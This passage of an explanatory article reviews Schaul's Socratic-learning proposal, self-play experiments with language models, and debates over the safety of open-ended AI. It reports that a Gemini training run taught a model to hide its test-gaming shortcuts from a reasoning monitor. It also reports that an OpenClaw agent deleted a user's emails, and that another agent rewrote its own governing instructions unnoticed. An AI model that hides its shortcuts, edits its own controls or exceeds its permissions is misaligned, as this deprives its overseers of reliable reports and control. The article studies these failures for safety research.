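Schaul then describes how the agent could take over more of this process. It could first choose which game to play and when to switch, much as a goal-conditioned agent can pursue different goals. Since games are code, it could also write new ones. It might start by making existing games harder, then combine them, and finally invent games from scratch.

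An agent that did both would be running the meta-game, which has no clear score. Schaul leaves open whether a measure like learning progress would be enough. It might not be, because an agent could invent a game of memorizing ever-longer made-up telephone directories and make steady progress without learning anything useful.

In the last step, the agent modifies itself, including parts of its own code or structure. Schaul argues that this can only raise the highest performance the agent could reach, because it could always leave a newly adjustable part unchanged. This is true of the agent's potential performance, but as Schaul notes, the learning process might still keep the agent from reaching it, and an agent that can change its learning rule might make the rule worse.

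### Is improvement limited only by resources?

Schaul claims that if the feedback and coverage conditions hold, only resources limit how far Socratic learning can go. Put this way, the claim is almost true by definition, because little except a lack of time or computation could stop an agent whose feedback always points the right way and which keeps getting the experience it needs. Meeting the two conditions is the hard part, and Schaul says that research hasn't established a method for it.

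A closed system may be unable to gain some capabilities, however good the method. It can work out the consequences of what it already contains, and these can be vast. AlphaZero, starting from rules that fit on a page, found strategies nobody had taught it. But a closed system can't discover facts that its contents leave open. The philosophers could prove any number of theorems over millennia of talk, but they would never learn how many moons Jupiter has. No proxy inside the system could reliably reward the right number, so the feedback condition fails for much of empirical science. In mathematics, by contrast, the answers follow from the axioms, which makes it the best case for Schaul's idea.

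### The Riemann hypothesis

In Schaul's own example, an agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. Its system also contains Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. There are two collections, one of theorems and conjectures and another, initially empty, of lemmas, the smaller results used in larger proofs. The agent gets one point each time Lean verifies a new proof of a statement in the first collection. The observer judges the agent only by whether it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. As the agent accumulates lemmas and gets better at breaking problems down, it proves more statements and eventually the hypothesis.

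Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, since an agent can't persuade Lean to accept a bad proof. But if we take the reward literally, it counts each new *proof*, so the agent could keep earning points by proving one easy theorem in endless slightly different ways. Rewarding only the first proof of each theorem would fix this, but the designer has to think of it before closing the system.

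Two years later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Lean's users verified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. The first and third checks tested the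 statement rather than the reasoning, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be useless. In Schaul's terms, they tested whether the proxy was aligned, and human experts did part of that work.

The checked feedback worked as Schaul had hoped, but the search was far from a closed system. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude, when asked to try the Riemann hypothesis, failed to resolve it but found a related result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the later attempt. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work to where they might apply, after which, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16. The proof therefore drew on Alpöge's guidance, OpenAI's result,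 and all the human mathematics that Claude had learned in training.

The growing collection of lemmas more closely resembles Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reported that Claude, working largely autonomously, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. But mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, and a human researcher chose the goal.

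Schaul's observer would have been satisfied on November 20 and stopped the system. But even for a mathematical problem, a yes-or-no measure left out much of what mathematicians wanted. They already assumed the hypothesis was true, and hoped a proof would bring new ideas they could use elsewhere. Williams writes that this proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it does.

### Experiments with self-play in language

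Researchers have also tried self-play with language models directly. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed these studies in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found them concentrated in areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

One that went beyond those areas came from Meta. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, play two roles. As Challenger it wrote requests, and as Solver it answered each one several times. A reward model scored the answers. If $V(q)$ is the average score of the answers to request $q$, and $\bar{V}$ is the average over all requests, the Challenger's learning signal is

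$$A(q) = \bar{V} - V(q)$$

Suppose the Solver averages 0.8 on one request and 0.4 on another. Then $\bar{V}$ is 0.6, so the Challenger gets −0.2 for the first request and +0.2 for the second, and it learns to write more requests like the second. The Solver learns to give more answers like its best ones.

In some runs this game eventually produced nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver often began answering most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. The researchers then added a second score, for which a frozen copy of the original model rated each exchange on seven criteria, such as clarity and usefulness. A high rating benefited both roles. They found that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely".

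The researchers had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The self-play model won 40.6% of the comparisons, about the same as a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts (40.9%). The original model would win a third of the time against itself, because it wins, ties and loses equally often. Applying self-play after ordinary training raised that model's win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%. Most of that gain came from open-ended conversation, and the model got worse at some other kinds of request. Without the second score, the win rate fell to 40.0%.

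These gains are real but depend on the kind of feedback Schaul distrusted. The training used no outside prompts, but the scores came from a reward model trained on preference data. With the other reward model, scores rose during training but benchmark results didn't. Kuba and colleagues accept that the reward model's judgment and human knowledge of the physical world both limit how good the system can get. The Challenger's incentive is also imperfect, because an impossible request lowers the Solver's score just as an instructive one does. After 1,000 rounds, its requests included one for a submarine that could dive to 100 meters using one scuba tank.

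Other experiments reached a plateau quickly. Yu and colleagues report a test in which models trained repeatedly on their own selected answers to math problems. In *EvoCoT* (2025), models wrote their own reasoning for questions with known answers and then trained on it.

| Model | Study | Before | Best reported | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Yu and colleagues | 37.1 | 40.3 (round 3) | little gain, or a loss |
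| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yu and colleagues | 45.3 | 50.6 (round 3) | little gain, or a loss |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | *EvoCoT* | 63.6 | 66.7 (round 2) | no further gain |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *EvoCoT* | 51.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |

The scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks and aren't comparable between the two studies. A weaker model in the second study, Llama3.1-8B, improved slightly in the first round and then declined.

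Both of Schaul's conditions seem to be involved. On coverage, *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which a model's questions look varied but keep testing the same skills, or cycle through the same few types from one round to the next. Yu and colleagues measured the variety of 1,000 requests written by each of several models. Without examples to start from, the best model covered the equivalent of 12 distinct kinds. Prompts that drew on a pool of 175 existing instructions raised the best result to about 29, compared with 20 for the pool itself. This doesn't refute Schaul, because a closed system can start with such a pool, but it shows how much may depend on what is put into the system before it is closed.

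*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes plateaus in long self-play runs to a problem generator that learned to game its reward. AI judges used for feedback are also easy to fool. Yu and colleagues tested them on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge, and DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the right answer only 36% of the time. Giving it explicit criteria raised this to 75%, which supports Schaul's preference for narrow scoring rules but still leaves a quarter of the judgments wrong.

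The proposed fixes often reopen the system to outside input. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a small number of human examples to stop self-play from drifting. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in a coding task that a model keeps improving only if each round contains more for it to learn. They suggest making the model larger as it learns and letting it seek outside information.

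These experiments don't settle whether Socratic learning can work. The models were small, and each experiment used only one game or one type of task, whereas Schaul's proposal relies on having many.

Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025), in *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, took up the idea of many games. They want players to change roles, scores to reflect several criteria, and rules to change over time. They say that a model is in a "data reproduction trap" if the distribution $p_t$ of its training data barely changes from round to round, and that it has escaped if the average change stays above some threshold $\Delta$:

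$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(p_t, p_{t-1}) > \Delta$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. A model that alternates between two sets of questions passes this test forever without encountering any new questions. This resembles the cycling described in *R-Diverse*. A model that descends into nonsense could also pass for a while. Wen and colleagues also want to extend the games to people around the world, whose conversations would supply new data. This is probably more practical than a closed system, but it gives up the independence from human input that Schaul set out to study.

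### How close is the tipping point?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the best-known recent figure on AI improving AI. It estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, then had one Claude model investigate how staff carried them out and another rate how automated they were. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous. The exact percentage warrants some caution because a Claude model was rating Claude's contribution.

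Anthropic's 26% measures who does the research, while Schaul's tipping point depends on where the improvement comes from, so the figure also doesn't mean that AI is about halfway there. People did the research behind AlphaZero, but nearly all of its skill came from self-play, so by Schaul's measure it was past the tipping point in its narrow domain. Conversely, a lab could hand all of its research to AI and still train its models on human text and ratings. Anthropic's research is also far from a closed system, since people set goals and supervise the work, and new information keeps coming in.

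The figure also doesn't distinguish work that a program can check from work that needs judgment. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They tested whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

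## Safety risks named in the two papers, and the objections

Researchers asked whether open-ended AI could be made safe well before Schaul and his colleagues wrote about it. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argued that this is difficult because designers influence such systems only indirectly. A designer who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but one who wants an open-ended search to produce intelligence has to guess which conditions will lead there, much as a regulator sets the rules of an economy without choosing its products.

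The experimenter's goals, the algorithm's rewards and the resulting agents' goals can therefore all differ. Evolution, for example, favored survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues don't see this only as a failure, because if people cared only about reproducing, much of what they value, such as justice and art, would disappear. But AI safety researchers usually try to keep a system's goals tied to its designer's, and it isn't clear how to do that with a search whose agents may need to develop goals beyond the ones it rewards.

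The paper's evidence on control is mixed. Breeders tamed foxes in about 30 generations, while an attempt to increase honey production led to killer bees. The paper makes few confident recommendations and mostly proposes experiments. In one, researchers would copy a running search, continue the copies with different random seeds, and measure how far they diverge. In another, a search would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

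### Five areas of risk

Hughes and colleagues addressed the subject four years later, when foundation models had made general open-ended systems look feasible. They organized the risks around how knowledge moves between people and AI: the AI builds on its own discoveries, and people learn from those discoveries and guide what it does next.

The most direct risk comes from what the system creates and does. A search for new molecules can turn up a poison as well as a medicine, and the danger grows if the system can act on its discoveries. The system might exploit a loophole in its instructions (specification gaming), or pursue a goal that matched the intended one in training but not elsewhere (goal misgeneralization). Since open-ended search is an aggressive form of exploration, the group suggests borrowing methods from reinforcement learning for keeping a learning agent away from dangerous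 actions and penalizing large side effects. These methods usually require someone to specify what counts as dangerous, which is harder when the system is supposed to reach situations nobody has described.

People also have to understand the results well enough to supervise the system, and the results get more complex over time. Studying each system's inner workings by hand would take a great deal of effort in every new domain. The group hope that automated interpretability, in which one model explains how another works, can keep up. Designers could also build systems whose purpose includes teaching people, or have AIs debate each other so that a human judge can follow the issues.

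Even a supervisor who understands a system may be unable to steer it. Engineers can change an ordinary agent's reward, but an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to change, and it is unpredictable by design. In a field as large as mathematics, it might also spend its time on obscure theorems. One remedy is to let people make some of the choices, as in Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by selecting the ones they liked. The system would also have to alert people to unexpected and important results, because nobody can ask about a discovery they don't know exists. Nobody yet knows how to direct such a system towards an objective without ending its open-endedness.

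Society may adapt too slowly to new technology, which affects markets and governments as well as individual users. Feedback loops can cause sudden damage, as in a flash crash, when automated trading helps drive prices down sharply within minutes. The group want researchers to study such effects in advance and decision-makers to be ready to change the rules quickly. Timing is difficult because regulators know little about a technology early on, and by the time they know more, it may be too entrenched to change.

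Finally, a combined system can cause harm even if each part is safe. Two systems that are each open-ended alone might both stop being open-ended when they interact, which would halt progress and leave people less able to respond to new problems. Because nobody can foresee every such failure, Hughes and colleagues want safety to be "anti-fragile", so that the combined system of people and AI gets stronger with each problem it meets. This requires good monitoring, a fast and coordinated response, and failures small enough to recover from. Hughes and colleagues don't show that the early failures will be that small.

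### Safety as a minimum specification

The group argue that safety and open-endedness researchers should work together, because the right solutions may depend on how the system is designed. They call solving these problems a "minimum specification" for any open-ended system worth building. They reason that a system is of little use to people who can't understand or direct it, so the same research makes the system both safer and more useful.

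This argument is persuasive for understanding and steering but weaker for misuse, because a system that designs poisons on request is very useful to someone who wants poison. A specification also needs a test, and the paper doesn't provide one that a lab could use to check whether its system is understandable or steerable enough.

The group's central safety argument rests on their point that a system is no longer open-ended for people if they can't learn from it. A lab that wants its system to be open-ended for human observers therefore has to make sure they can follow what it does, whether or not the lab cares about safety for its own sake.

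But a company could keep running a system after nobody can follow it and it no longer meets the definition. Its output might still be valuable, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be even if it were too long for anyone to read. Learnability also requires little understanding. Suppose an inspector's prediction error falls from 100 to 99 after a year of studying a system's designs, and keeps falling a little with each new one. The inspector is learning, but still can't predict the designs well enough to approve them.

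An observer can also learn to predict a harmful system. For example, a system might write computer viruses, each more ingenious than the last, in a style that security experts gradually learn to anticipate. Because its output is novel and learnable, the system is open-ended, yet it is dangerous throughout. Choosing a loss that concerns harm wouldn't fix this, because the loss measures how well the observer predicts the harm rather than how much harm the system does. Learnability helps with oversight, but someone still has to decide how to act on what they learn.

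### Schaul on checking and intervening

In his solo paper, Schaul mainly discusses the danger that feedback inside the system will drift from what the outside observer wants. He lists gradual misalignment and time as limits on Socratic learning. Athens executed Socrates for "corrupting the youth", and Schaul takes this as a hint that a Socratic process may not stay aligned either.

Schaul hopes that filtering out language games that do more harm than good will make the problem more manageable. The filter, which he calls a "meta-critic", doesn't have to be right about each answer the agent writes, and it can judge a game after the agent has played it for a while. He adds that detecting bad behaviour after it emerges may be much easier than designing games that prevent it.

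Judging games one at a time could still miss flaws that add up. Suppose each of 1,000 games teaches a useful skill and also a slight tendency to flatter the judge. Every game might pass, because the benefit of the skill outweighs the harm of the flattery, but an agent that played all of them could end up flattering the judge heavily. Schaul's filter would work better if the games had different flaws that tended to cancel out.

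Schaul expects the builders of a real ASI to check its training continually and probably to intervene, rather than leave it sealed. They could read a description of each game, see how often the agent plays it, track how quickly it improves, and adjust the games. If an agent became a better negotiator by learning to lie, for example, they could reduce the share of negotiation games. This would be harder if the agent chose its own games, and Schaul acknowledges that this freedom could bring additional risks of misalignment.

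Neither paper predicts when ASI will arrive. The 2024 group paper says that only a few steps may remain before foundation models can be open-ended. It calls for governance that adapts quickly but doesn't propose particular laws. Schaul's solo paper doesn't discuss regulation. He is also one of the many co-authors of *AI for Social Good* (2020), which gives practical guidelines for AI researchers who work with charities and other outside experts.

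### Detecting bad behaviour afterwards

How easy it is to detect bad behaviour depends on the evidence the agent leaves. Developers often monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google accidentally subjected this reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. A shortcut here means earning a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

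According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61% during training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs reflect the true number, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46, while anyone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

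In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger runs.

Google's researchers did find the problem afterwards, by looking at the solutions as well as the reasoning, so the case partly supports Schaul. It also shows how training can make the evidence unreliable. If a meta-critic drops every game in which it detects bad behaviour, the agent will still learn from the games in which bad behaviour went undetected. The builders would therefore need some checks that don't influence training, like the outside observer in Schaul's closed system. But whenever they intervene because of such a check, it starts to influence training, so they may have to keep finding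 new ones.

Monitors may also learn less from written reasoning as models improve. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models.

### The case for putting safety first

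Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), a group of German researchers who accept the 2024 definition, make the most direct criticism. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, they wrote that the DeepMind group and Ecoffet's team had only "touched on" the risks. They argue that novelty itself creates danger, because nobody can approve all the future output of a system that never stops surprising its observers. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent is easier to predict because its fixed reward gives some idea of what it will try to do.

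An unpredictable system isn't always unsafe, however. The risk depends on whether the *harm* is hard to predict. AlphaGo's moves surprised professionals, but everyone knew it would only place stones on a board. Learnability also means that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting the system. The argument is therefore stronger against approving a system only once than against open-endedness in general.

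The same researchers developed this point in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. If $h(A)$ is the harm done by artifact $A$, and $M_t$ is what the observer has learned by time $t$, the estimated risk is

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

and an artifact is acceptable if its risk is no more than some threshold $\epsilon$. Safety certification fails if an earlier artifact is below the threshold and a later one is above it. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, next month's designs might have a risk of 0.002 and next year's a risk of 0.05.

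Both estimates in this formula use what the observer knows at time $t$, so the observer can already see that next year's designs are too risky. The formula misses a case that is probably more dangerous, in which next year's designs also look safe today but turn out not to be. To cover that case, the definition would have to compare today's estimate for an artifact with a later estimate for the same artifact.

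The ICML paper supports its argument with incidents involving OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In one, an agent's memory filled up and the software discarded an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting its user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. The email incident was mainly a memory failure, which could happen to an agent with an ordinary fixed task. The self-editing agent is closer to an open-ended system, and it shows how long a problem can go undetected.

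The researchers also say that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. One of their examples is OpenClaw, which gained over 300,000 users within 60 days. An audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its library of add-on skills. But one fast-growing product doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. AlphaGo's training produced new strategies quickly and harmed nobody, because Go is a harmless domain. The trade-off is more plausible for agents that act in the world, where checking that they are safe takes time.

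Their list also includes problems that follow a failure. Small changes can send an open-ended system down a very different path, which makes a failure hard to reproduce or trace to a cause. It may then be unclear who is responsible, since the developers didn't design or foresee the behaviour.

Sheth and colleagues propose remedies that adapt as the system changes. Monitors that use little compute would check every artifact and pass suspicious ones to more capable supervisors, including people. Limits on complexity would keep new artifacts simple enough for those supervisors to evaluate, and search could stay close to behaviours already known to be safe. Testers would attack the whole process instead of a single version of the model. They also suggest requiring systems to explain their reasoning in natural language, though Google's training run shows that developers would have to avoid penalizing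 what those explanations reveal.

Their disagreement with the 2024 group is smaller than the 2026 title suggests. Both groups want people to stay able to understand and direct these systems, and want safety methods that adapt. Hughes and colleagues already said that nobody should be trying to build a powerful open-ended system with unsolved problems of this kind. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary from a co-author's institute, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, says that safety research must advance "alongside capabilities", which is close to the 2024 group's "in tandem". The ICML paper is unclear about whether safety work must come first. Its title refers to deployment, its statement of position says that the risks must be addressed before "further development", and a later passage says the aim is not to constrain development broadly.

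They differ more over who should do the checking. The 2024 paper mainly sets out research problems, while Sheth and colleagues want governments to require audits and want companies to evaluate the risks with outside experts. These measures would help because the group's minimum specification lacks a test, and someone other than the developer would have to judge whether a system met it. The 2024 authors don't appear to have published a reply to either paper.

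Hughes and colleagues say that people will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of ASI, just as societies have developed new norms to govern increasingly capable humans. The critics agree that open-ended systems could help, for instance by searching for weaknesses in other models or supervising other open-ended systems. But they say a method for finding weaknesses can also produce failures nobody has tested for.

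Solving every safety problem before deployment may not be possible, since some failures appear only when people use a system, as the OpenClaw incidents did. A more workable rule would be to start in simulations and other restricted settings, and to give a system more freedom only as evidence of its safety improves. The ICML paper similarly recommends limiting real-world actions in high-stakes uses while oversight methods mature.
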